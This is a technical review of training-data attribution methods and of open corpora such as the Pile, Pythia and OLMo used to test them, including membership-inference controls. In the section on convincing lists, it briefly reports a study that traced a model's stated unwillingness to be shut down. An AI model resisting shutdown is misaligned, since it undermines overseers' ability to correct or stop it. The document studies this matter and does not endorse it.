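# Open training corpora with published splits as testbeds for training-data attribution

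## What attribution methods claim, and why checking them needs known training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to a given behaviour of the model. Developers want these estimates so they can trace bad outputs to their source and choose better training text, and people who own the text might want them as a basis for credit or payment. Researchers have proposed many methods that will produce numbers for almost any model, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether they are right. Checking them requires knowing the training data, which the developers of most deployed models keep secret. Much of the testing therefore has to use public corpora and models trained openly on them.

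### How documents shape a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its millions or billions of parameters, which are adjusted during training. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of documents and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up a little. Finally, it moves all the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, which lowers the loss on the batch. Pretraining, the long first stage, repeats this over billions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific collection.

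Developers usually save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. They also divide the corpus before training begins into a training split, which the model learns from, and a held-out split for validation or testing. The loss on the held-out split measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on.

A document can affect the model only through the training steps that used its gradient. But each step starts from the parameters produced by all the earlier steps, and the final parameters don't record how each document changed them.

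### A claim about a model that nobody trained

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the question in the form that the field has mostly kept: how would the model's predictions change if one training point were missing? Write z for the document and f for whatever measurement of the model is of interest. The effect of z is then

f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

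Usually f is the loss on a query, the output or test text whose causes we want to find. If the query is "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and the loss on it goes up when z is missing, the difference is positive and z made the model more likely to produce that sentence. If the loss goes down, z made the sentence less likely. A method's attribution score for z is its estimate of this difference, and the candidate pool is the set of documents it has to score. The model trained without z is the counterfactual. Usually nobody has trained that model, so the score is an untested prediction.

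The difference in this definition depends partly on chance, because two training runs on identical data give different models if the initial parameters or the order of the documents differ. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the difference over training randomness. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that such an average describes the training recipe and doesn't show where one particular model picked up a habit. It fixes the initial parameters and the data order, so that only the data varies and the difference for that one model has an exact value.

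The kind of change made to the training data also matters. Matlin and colleagues distinguish removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole data mixture, and warn that an estimate for one of these does not support conclusions about another. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If a corpus holds ten copies of a press release, deleting one may change almost nothing, although deleting all ten would remove the content from the model. Methods nonetheless tend to treat the effect of removing a group as roughly the sum of the effects of removing each document alone. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Bergson*, the paper describing their attribution software.

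### Contributing and supporting

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A contributive source is a training document that influenced the output. A corroborative source supports the output, whether or not the model trained on it. Their running example is a model that gives the diameter of the Moon as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page that gives the same figure but was written after training ended would corroborate the answer without having contributed to it.

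In practice, documents also often contribute to an answer without supporting it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public web corpus of 365 million passages, and looked for the sources of its factual answers. For a prompt about one person's native language, Dutch, the top-ranked passage gave only the person's birthplace, Amsterdam, which is a sensible basis for guessing the answer.

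Chang and colleagues also measured the difference by comparing TrackStar, their own attribution method, with BM25, a standard text-search formula that matches shared words and does not use the model. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if a supporting passage always came first, was 0.687, against 0.338 for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's raised it by 0.83%. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised that probability by only 0.52%, against 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

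These figures are decent evidence that stating a fact and making a model more likely to produce it are separate properties of a text, although the two aligned more closely in larger models and with more training. The figures do not prove that TrackStar found the real causes, because they measure the effect of one extra step at the end of training rather than the effect of removing a passage before training starts.

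### The influence function

Koh and Liang avoided retraining by borrowing the influence function from robust statistics, where it estimates how a fitted model responds to a very small change in the weight of one data point. For a document z and a query q, with signs chosen to fit the definition of removal above, the score is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss, all evaluated at the final parameters. Dividing the expression by the number of training documents gives the predicted rise in the query's loss when z is removed. Some papers put a minus sign in front because they predict the effect of adding weight to z instead of removing it.

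The right-hand factor, ∇L(z), is the document's gradient, which gives the direction in which z was pulling the parameters. A text the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient near zero and so gets a small score. The left-hand factor gives the parameter changes that would affect the model's output for this particular query.

The Hessian H in the middle is a square table of second derivatives, with a row and a column for every parameter, and it describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The rest of the corpus holds the parameters in place along sharply curved directions, so losing one document hardly shifts them there, but they can move a long way along flat directions without raising the loss much. Multiplying by the inverse of H therefore shrinks the sharply curved directions and stretches the flat ones. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance"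 of the other training points to the removal of z.

The formula takes little compute compared with retraining because the query's half of the product, ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹, has to be computed only once. Each document then requires one gradient and one dot product.

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss, and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). Logistic regression with suitable regularisation meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual effects of removal matched closely for a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits. Language models don't meet them, because developers rarely train to convergence, many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and the Hessian can have flat or downward-curving directions that leave it without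 a usable inverse. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant along the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what these departures do. They split the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. the formula describes retraining that starts from the finished model, while real retraining starts from scratch;
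2. damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones;
3. training had not converged;
4. the formula is a straight-line approximation;
5. software solves the equations only approximately.

The first three dominated in every model they examined. For most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller.

They interpret influence functions as a fairly accurate answer to a different question, namely how the model would respond locally to losing z while keeping its other predictions about the same. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. They argue that on the third point this is the better question, since retraining an unfinished model mixes the effect of losing z with the effect of training for longer. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a model would have been like without certain documents. When Koh and Liang reported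 an early match for a small convolutional network, they had removed each point and continued training from the existing parameters, which is the kind of retraining the formula suits.

### The main families of methods

Gradient similarity omits the Hessian and scores a document by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's. TracIn does this at several checkpoints and combines the results. This can help with facts the model learned early, because their gradients have become small by the end of training.

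EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Hessian by treating layers as independent. It builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates the curvature along the resulting directions. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, but only to some layers and over a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

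TRAK and TrackStar use random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. They then estimate the curvature from correlations among these shortened gradients. TrackStar also scales all gradients to the same length, which keeps long irrelevant passages from ranking near the top, and gives less weight to directions that all queries of one type share. Chang and colleagues could therefore store the shortened gradients for all of C4 once and reuse them for any later query. They took up 87 terabytes of disk.

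SOURCE and MAGIC are trajectory-based, meaning they follow the training steps rather than looking only at the final model. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that they therefore don't need to assume the model has converged. MAGIC works backwards from the query through every training step to obtain the exact derivative with respect to each document's weight, but using that derivative to predict the effect of removing a document is still a linear extrapolation. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the method works only for training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the data. SOURCE, introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), needs less computation because it divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature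 as constant within each.

Bayesian influence functions do not use the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly sample many sets of parameters near the final ones and record the losses of the document and the query at each. If the two losses rise and fall together, the document counts as influential. The result depends on the quality of the sampling, and Kreer and colleagues found sampling harder for language models than for image classifiers.

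Researchers compare these methods with baselines that aren't designed to measure the influence of training data. The usual baseline is BM25, a keyword search algorithm. Another is representation similarity, which compares the internal activations that two texts produce in the model, or the vectors that a separate embedding model assigns them. If an attribution method does no better than keyword search on a test, either the method or the test has a problem.

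### Why a convincing list is not evidence

Every attribution method returns a top ten for any query, but reading those training passages can't establish whether the model learned from them. Grosse and colleagues looked for the passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The scene seems a persuasive match, but it may rank high merely because it resembles the query in ways that show up in the gradients, rather than because the model learned something from it. Grosse and colleagues validated their scores against the local response function that Bae and colleagues had defined, but they say they did not address how well that function captures what happens in training.

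Sometimes the search method itself guarantees that the retrieved documents resemble the query. Grosse and colleagues saved computation by narrowing some searches with TF-IDF, a filter based on word overlap. Worledge and colleagues observe that such a filter ensures every document examined is related in meaning to the query. The ten highest-scoring documents would therefore look relevant even if the scores were random.

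Odd-looking results are hard to interpret. For the statement that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar ranked an announcement for a comics podcast first. Chang and colleagues consider this noise, which seems right, but they also found many passages that state no fact and still affect the model's predictions.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) got further because they controlled the training data. They trained small models with and without the sentences that link the two entities of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and kept only the facts that the model trained without them failed to learn. They then ranked the most influential sentences for each fact with a method closely related to EK-FAC. Only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. Not all of the one-entity sentences are mistakes, since such a sentence can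 make the entity's name a more likely answer, and for rarer entities the removed set had included sentences of this kind. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the method scales gradients to equal length, which inflates the weight of a single name in a very short text. Someone who had only the list of top sentences could have invented an explanation for why either kind was influential.

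### What a check requires

The direct test of an attribution would be to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the results. This is feasible for one document and a small model, but not for a whole corpus. Scoring every passage of C4 this way would take 365 million training runs, each over a corpus of 160 billion tokens, and Chang and colleagues describe pretraining as expensive to perform even once. One run per document would not be enough either, because the effect of a single passage is likely to be small compared with the chance differences between two runs on the same data. Each comparison would need to be repeated, or every source of randomness strictly controlled.

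Any substitute that takes less compute still depends on the training record. Without it, nobody outside the developer can tell whether a high-scoring document was in the training data, or whether the real source is missing from the candidate pool. Published parameters do not supply this information. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, where only the final checkpoint is public, methods like MAGIC and SOURCE can study fine-tuning but not pretraining. Pythia, a suite of models trained on a public corpus called the Pile, is one of the exceptions that let researchers test methods against pretraining itself.

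With an open corpus, four kinds of ground truth become available:

- Membership: the published splits show which documents the model trained on, and a document from outside the training data cannot have contributed to anything.
- Random insertion: if developers choose by lot which documents go into a training run, comparing the chosen with the rejected measures what inclusion did.
- Retraining on subsets: researchers train many models on random parts of the corpus and compare the measured effects with the predicted ones, usually as a rank correlation that goes by the name of linear datamodeling score (LDS).
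- Planted or removed information: researchers add an invented fact to the corpus, or take a real one out, and test whether the scores lead back to the documents that carried it.

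## What an open testbed has to publish: the Pile, Pythia and their successors

An open testbed is a public corpus, the models trained on it, and as much of the training record as the developers release. Seven parts of that record matter for attribution: the text, its division into training and held-out splits, the order in which the model read the tokenised text, the checkpoints, the optimizer state, repeated runs with other random seeds, and the training code. Researchers can get nearly all of this for Pythia and for PolyPythias, a later set of repeated runs on the Pile. The text is now the hardest part to get because of a copyright dispute.

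### Which methods and checks need which parts

| Method or check | Parts it needs |
|---|---|
| BM25 | Text |
| EK-FAC influence functions | Text, final parameters |
| TrackStar | Text, final parameters, optimizer state |
| TracIn, SOURCE | Text, several checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Text in exact order, starting parameters, optimizer state, training code |
| Telling trained from untrained documents | Held-out split, data order |
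| Retraining on subsets, planting information | Text, training code |
| Inserting documents into an existing run | Checkpoint with optimizer state, data order, training code |

When a developer releases only the final weights, SOURCE and MAGIC can be used to study only fine-tuning. SOURCE can work from a handful of checkpoints, but MAGIC needs the training state at every step. The software Quirke and colleagues wrote therefore trains the model itself and saves intermediate states. The number of saved states grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 143,000 steps would require a few hundred. Public checkpoints a thousand steps apart aren't enough for MAGIC. Someone would have to rerun the steps in between, which requires the data order, the optimizer state and the code.

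The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to calculate how much to change the parameter. If researchers restart training from the parameters alone, these averages start again from zero and the next steps differ from those of the original run. TrackStar also needs the squared-gradient averages to rescale gradients before comparing them.

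Researchers who retrain on subsets don't need a published model, because they train all the models themselves. They can use any public text, though in practice limited compute restricts them to small models or short runs.

Repeating a training run with different random seeds (the numbers that determine its random choices) shows how much a model's behaviour varies when the documents stay the same.

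### How EleutherAI built the Pile

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pile on 31 December 2020. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. The largest are Pile-CC, a filtered set of web pages (227 GiB); Books3, a collection of published books (101 GiB); computer code from GitHub (95 GiB); and medical papers from PubMed Central (90 GiB). The smaller sources include court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs and Enron emails. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) counts 211 million documents in total.

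The Pile is 825 GiB before repetition and 1,254 GiB after. Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they considered best, so one pass over the Pile covers Wikipedia about three times, PubMed Central twice, Books3 one and a half times and Pile-CC once. Removing a Wikipedia article from a Pile training run therefore means removing about three copies.

Gao and colleagues drew the validation and test splits uniformly at random, each with 0.1% of the data. The datasheet gives about 1.4 GiB for each split, while the appendix to the Pile paper gives 2 GiB for the two together. Gao and colleagues set aside about 10 GiB in total and kept what they didn't use for the two splits in reserve. They then deleted from the training split any document identical to a held-out one. This step was essential because the Pile repeats some documents, so a Wikipedia article in the test split could easily have had another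 copy in training.

These splits are valuable for attribution because the held-out documents were chosen at random. They come from the same sources and period as the training documents, in about the same proportions, so on average the two groups differ only in whether the model could have read them. In splits made by publication date, the two groups also differ in when they were published.

The deletion step caught only verbatim copies, so it missed near-duplicates that differed by as little as a stray header or a changed date. Gao and colleagues searched for near-duplicates within each of two sources, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They used MinHash, which reduces each document to a few numbers that documents with much wording in common tend to share. With the threshold set at an estimated overlap of one half, they found duplicate rates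 of 26% in Pile-CC and 28% in OpenWebText2. They ran no such search on the other 20 sources or across the whole corpus, because their machines didn't have enough memory. A news story could therefore be in the test split from one web collection and in the training split from the other. Gao and colleagues warn that documents may be duplicated across the splits, which can spoil a test that treats held-out text as unseen.

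### Pythia and the record of what it read

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the standard Pile and once on a version from which they had removed near-duplicates across the whole corpus, using a similarity threshold of 0.87. EleutherAI later added models with 14 and 31 million parameters.

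Each run took 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or just under 300 billion tokens in total. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 on. In their survey of earlier model families, BLOOM had 8 checkpoints and OPT had 2.

All the Pythia models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same batches in the same order. EleutherAI published the tokenised data and a script that reproduces the data loader, so anyone with the files can look up the exact batch used at, say, step 70,000. Biderman and colleagues used this record to test whether a passage's position in training affects the chance that the model memorises it word for word, which they could not have done with only the text and the final model. They found that position has no effect.

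The data loader also shows which documents in the training split a model actually read. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, but the standard models trained on only 300 billion. Roughly a tenth of the training data never reached them, so a document can belong to the training split without being a member. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times, reading some documents twice and others once. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone studying the effects of the data to take counts from the data loader, and I think a membership test should do at least that.

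Models train on sequences, whose boundaries don't match those of documents. According to the Pile paper's figures, an average Books3 book is 538 KiB long, which is well over 100,000 tokens and fills more than fifty sequences. An average Wikipedia article has fewer than 300 tokens and shares its sequence with other documents. A method that scores sequences therefore produces partial scores for a book and mixed scores for an article. Researchers have to add up the partial scores and divide the mixed ones before they can claim anything about a document.

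Biderman and colleagues also showed that the released parts are enough to rerun the end of training with different data. They changed most of the masculine pronouns in the last 7% of the training data to feminine ones and retrained from the checkpoint before it, then did the same for the last 21% in another experiment. The altered models scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. This provides a real counterfactual with a small part of the compute of a full run, but the edit affected thousands of documents late in training. The effect of one document, or of text from early in training, would be much harder to detect.

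EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* supplies the optimizer state needed for exact reruns of the 1-billion-parameter model at all 154 checkpoints. Even with these files, a rerun may not be identical, because differences in software or hardware can change the arithmetic slightly. Pythia Paths, an unsigned technical note on the suite, sensibly proposes replaying a single step to check whether the loss and the resulting parameters match the original. Until someone does that, a difference between a rerun and the published model could come from the software or hardware rather than the data. It is safer to compare two reruns on the same setup, one with the documents being studied and one without.

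### Repeated runs: PolyPythias

Pythia has only one run for each model size and version of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that makes 50 runs, and the new ones alone have about 7,000 checkpoints.

Overall accuracy on standard tests was mostly stable across seeds. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers, and both had loss spikes during training. Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between each run and the original with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On multiple-choice science questions it settled at around 0.5, so two models with nearly the same score often get different questions right. For attribution, this means that a list of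 documents behind one model's answer may explain an answer that training again with the same recipe and text would not reliably produce.

Each new seed changes the initial parameters, the data order and the sequences themselves. The sequences change because the training software shuffles documents before packing them together, so a document has different neighbours in each run. To separate the effects of initial parameters and data order, EleutherAI trained six more models with 160 million parameters. According to the model page for *pythia-160m-seed1*, three differ from the original only in data order and three only in initial parameters. EleutherAI also provides the order files for seeds 0 to 9.

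Van der Wal and colleagues describe all their runs as using the standard Pile, but Pythia Paths traces the original 14-million and 31-million-parameter models in their comparison to the deduplicated version. EleutherAI's documentation is consistent with this. Its *Pythia-14M-deduped* page describes a model trained only on the deduplicated text, and its *PolyPythias* collection page lists deduplicated models beside seeds 1 to 9 at both sizes. If Pythia Paths is right, how well those seeds agree with the original models partly reflects the difference in data. Comparing seeds 1 to 9 with one another avoids this problem, and the three larger sizes don't have it.

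PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that did ten training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but that group has not released its checkpoints.

### Books3 and access to the Pile

Shawn Presser, an independent developer, prepared Books3 from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated books. EleutherAI included all 196,640 books in the Pile because long texts help models learn to use distant context. In July 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, forced Books3 offline with takedown notices under US copyright law. By 2024 the whole Pile was no longer on its official site, although copies still circulated on file-sharing services. In August 2024 three authors filed a class action against Anthropic over training on pirated books.

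Other sources are disputed too. In July 2024, Proof News and Wired reported that the Pile contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos. YouTube considers scraping subtitles a breach of its terms.

The models and checkpoints remain available, but researchers no longer have an official, lawful source for the text that goes with them. Leaving out Books3 doesn't fully solve the problem, because it makes up 12% of the Pile by size, counting its repeats. A researcher who scores only the remaining sources may be searching a pool that lacks the text that caused an answer, and this is very likely for queries about novels. Training a new model without the books is scientifically valid, but its results can't be compared directly with earlier ones for Pythia.

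The order files don't avoid the problem, since EleutherAI's instructions begin with downloading the Pile and tokenising it. A copy without Books3 would not match the positions recorded in the files. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the tokenised text already in Pythia's order, in files of 30 GB each. But software can turn tokens back into words, so a complete tokenised copy still contains the books. Many published Pile experiments are therefore technically possible to repeat, but a university would need legal advice on whether it may do so.

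### Newer open releases

In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text whose licences permit training, along with two models named Comma. Common Corpus is another large collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. Both address the copyright problem, but a corpus becomes a testbed only when someone also publishes models trained on it and a record of that training.

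The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has gone furthest in publishing such records. Ai2 trained its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a mid-training stage. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) started from the released checkpoint and optimizer state from before that stage and reconstructed the data order from the published seed. They could then repeat the stage with some documents replaced at random. Ai2 has also released three runs of the stage with different seeds. The runs share all earlier training, so comparing them measures only the variation that arises in about the last 1% of training.

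Finding documents outside OLMo 2's training data took more work than it would have with the Pile's splits. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 TiB of released training data for overlaps of 40 words or more with their candidate documents, and discarded 156 candidates. The remaining candidates could still contain shorter overlaps or paraphrases.

Ai2 has since released the Olmo 3 family (November 2025), with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs among the published parts. Ai2 then released Olmo Hybrid in March 2026 and, on 30 November 2026, Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents Pythia as the precedent for the new suite. *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, counts 1,707 intermediate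 checkpoints. Olmicro's small sizes should suit experiments that require repeated training. Its layers also mix attention with a recurrent design, so researchers could test whether attribution methods work outside the standard transformer.

A "fully open" release does not necessarily include a held-out split, the data order or runs from several seeds, so anyone planning an attribution test has to check for each separately.

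| Release | Published parts | What a tester still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | Random held-out splits, data order, checkpoints, ten runs at each of five sizes | Lawful access to the Pile |
| OLMo 2 1B | Text, checkpoints, optimizer state, reconstructible order, three mid-training seeds | Which documents the model never read |
| Olmo 3 | Text, code, checkpoints, logs | Held-out split, data order, other seeds |
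| Olmicro | Text, code, checkpoints, evaluations | Held-out split, data order, other seeds |
| SmolLM (Hugging Face) | Small models, pretraining text | Held-out split, data order, other seeds |
| Common Pile with Comma | Licensed text, two models | Held-out split, data order, other seeds |
| Common Corpus | Licensed and public-domain text | A model trained on it, with its split, order and seeds |

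Researchers who can't find a suitable release can make their own. In *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and Koyejo (2025) test membership inference on documents that were and weren't used in training, taken from the Pile for Pythia and from Dolma for OLMo. They also trained their own GPT-2-Large on the public web corpus FineWeb-Edu. Training a model gives researchers control over the split, the order and the seed, but they have to pay for the run, which usually keeps the model small.

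## What a held-out split can test: telling trained documents from untrained ones

A document cannot have contributed to a model's behaviour if the model wasn't trained on it, so researchers can use the held-out split as a negative control. They mix trained and untrained documents in one candidate pool and check whether an attribution method's scores distinguish the two. This takes little compute because it requires no retraining. But the result is easy to misread, because some methods give high scores to untrained documents for good reason.

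### Running the control

1. Pick a checkpoint and look up in the data order which documents the model had read by then.
2. Draw members and non-members at random, say 1,000 of each, with the same share from each source.
3. Put them in one pool without labels and have the method score every document for a set of queries.
4. For each query, measure how well the scores separate the two groups, then average over queries.
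5. Repeat with BM25 or another baseline that ignores the model. If that baseline separates the groups, the split is at fault.

The usual measure for step 4 is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, the tester lowers a threshold through the scores and plots the share of members above it against the share of non-members above it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member outscores a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members score 9, 6 and 2, and two non-members score 5 and 1. The member scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 2 against 5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Scores that carry no information about membership give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the method tends to rank non-members higher.

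With 1,000 documents in each group, the AUC of a useless method has a standard error of about 0.013, so a result of 0.52 is weak evidence that the method works. With 100 in each group, the standard error is about 0.04.

Because attribution scores can be negative, ranking documents by raw score can give even a perfect method an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a method returned the true effect of removing each document. Every non-member would score exactly zero, while members would score above zero if they made the query more likely and below zero if they made it less likely. If members were split evenly between the two, a random member would outscore a random non-member half the time. Ranking by the absolute value of the score fixes this and gives the perfect method an AUC of 1. Testers can also count the non-members among the top 100 documents. The perfect method would place none there, while a method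 that can't detect membership would place about as many non-members as members.

### Why the split has to be random

If the training and held-out documents differ in any way besides membership, a method can separate them without detecting anything about training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If someone added the same opening phrase to every training document and no held-out document, a program could identify the members almost perfectly by looking for the phrase, even if the model had retained nothing.

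Researchers in the neighbouring field of membership inference, who try to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a text, learned this from their own mistakes. Many of them tested their methods, called attacks, on models without a published held-out split. They took members from sources that the model had probably read, and non-members from the same sources after the model's training data ended. WikiMIA, a popular test set of this kind, uses Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

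Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such test sets with "blind" classifiers, which use only the text, not the model. On WikiMIA, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members, the best published attack caught 43.2% of members, while a blind classifier that counts words caught 94.7%. Another, which extracts the dates mentioned in each article and guesses "member" if none fall in 2023 or later, caught 52.3%. Blind classifiers also beat the best reported attack on the other seven sets.

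Careful matching didn't solve the problem. One of the eight sets matched Project Gutenberg books by their original publication dates, but the site had changed its preface format between the two collections, including a link that ended in .html instead of .htm. Another set compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a file name tied to a conference deadline that month.

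*LLM Dataset Inference*, by Maini, Jia and colleagues, demonstrated the same confusion by comparing held-out Wikipedia articles from the Pile with articles from after 2023. The Pythia models they tested had been trained on neither group. Their attack, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. It tended to label the older articles as members, with an AUC of about 0.7. On the Pile's actual training and validation articles, its AUC was about 0.5.

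The Pile's random held-out splits avoid this problem. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested seven of the Pile's sources with a word-counting classifier. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 on each, compared with 0.99 on WikiMIA. Das and colleagues recommend the Pile for future tests, along with DataComp-LM, whose developers drew training pools at random from a much larger web crawl. Most DataComp-LM models were trained on only a filtered part of their pool, so testers have to apply the same filter to the non-members.

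### What a score means for a document the model never read

Influence functions almost always give a held-out document a nonzero score, although removing it would change nothing because the model never trained on it. Their formula, ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), is the same whether or not document z was in the training data.

The derivation gives document z a small extra weight ε in the average training loss, which moves the best parameters by −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z). A member of a corpus of n documents already has a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes it. A held-out document has a weight of zero, so setting ε to +1/n adds it. The score therefore predicts how much the query's loss would rise if a member were removed, or fall if a held-out document were added.

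Two similar articles about Warsaw, one in the training split and one in the test split, will have nearly the same gradients, and so nearly the same scores for the query "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". Both scores may be accurate even though only the trained article contributed to the model's prediction, because removing that article would hurt the prediction about as much as adding the other would help it. A method could therefore estimate every effect correctly and still get an AUC near 0.5 on the control.

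Training on a document also changes the document's own gradient, usually by making it smaller. A model with a single parameter θ shows how. Let training set θ to the average of n numbers, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each number z, so that the gradient is θ − z. Write m for the average of the other n − 1 numbers. If z was not in the training data, θ equals m and the gradient on z is m − z. If z was in the training data, it has pulled θ towards itself, and the gradient is

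(m − z)(1 − 1/n)

Training on z shrinks its gradient by 10% when there are ten numbers, but by far too little to detect when there are 200 million. In linear regression with p parameters and n examples, the average shrinkage is p/n, so models with more parameters fit each example more closely. Language models are too different from either case for these formulas to predict the size of the effect.

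The shrinkage wrongly gives members smaller attribution scores than equally relevant non-members, so members fall slightly in the part of the ranking that people read. The effect varies by method. TrackStar's rescaling removes the difference in size and leaves only differences in direction. MAGIC would pass the control trivially, because the training record it works from already shows which documents were members.

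If the control fails, a high score is not evidence that the model was trained on the document. This matters most to outsiders, such as a publisher who wants to know whether a company used its articles. If half of the top-ranked documents turn out not to be in the training data, that is also a concrete reason to distrust a plausible top ten. But the failure doesn't show that the trained documents' scores are wrong as estimates of the effect of removing those documents, because testing those estimates requires retraining.

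### Passing one test and failing the other

A method can detect which documents were in the training set without attributing any output to them. A simple membership attack, for example, computes the model's loss on each document and classifies those with low loss as members. If it worked perfectly, it would pass the control with an AUC of 1. But its scores don't depend on the query, so it would give the same ranking of documents for a sentence about Warsaw as for a line of computer code.

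Conversely, attribution scores can predict the effects of training data without revealing membership. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) tested four attribution methods, including influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, on small image classifiers with random, untrained parameters. An untrained model has no members, so nothing computed from it can reveal membership. The scores still predicted the results of training on different subsets better than chance, with an LDS significantly above zero, and TRAK did best. Presumably, similar images have similar gradients even in a random network, and this similarity alone gives some information about which images will help with which predictions.

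For language models, a method that relied only on this kind of similarity could do reasonably well in retraining tests but would score 0.5 on the control. A researcher needs both tests to know how much of a method's success depends on what the particular model learned.

### The missing experiment

A literature search found no study that uses attribution methods to score held-out documents from the Pile, or documents that Pythia or OLMo had not seen in training. This is surprising, since Pythia's splits and data order are public and the experiment requires no model training.

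Existing attribution benchmarks do not test whether a method can tell trained documents from untrained ones. *DATE-LM*, by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), covers training data selection, the filtering of toxic or biased text, and factual attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports AUC, but defines it as the probability that a document behind a fact outranks another document in the pool. *DataDignity* (2026) evaluates on "held-out" documents, but they are held out only from the scoring model it trains for attribution, and the language model under study may have been trained on all of them.

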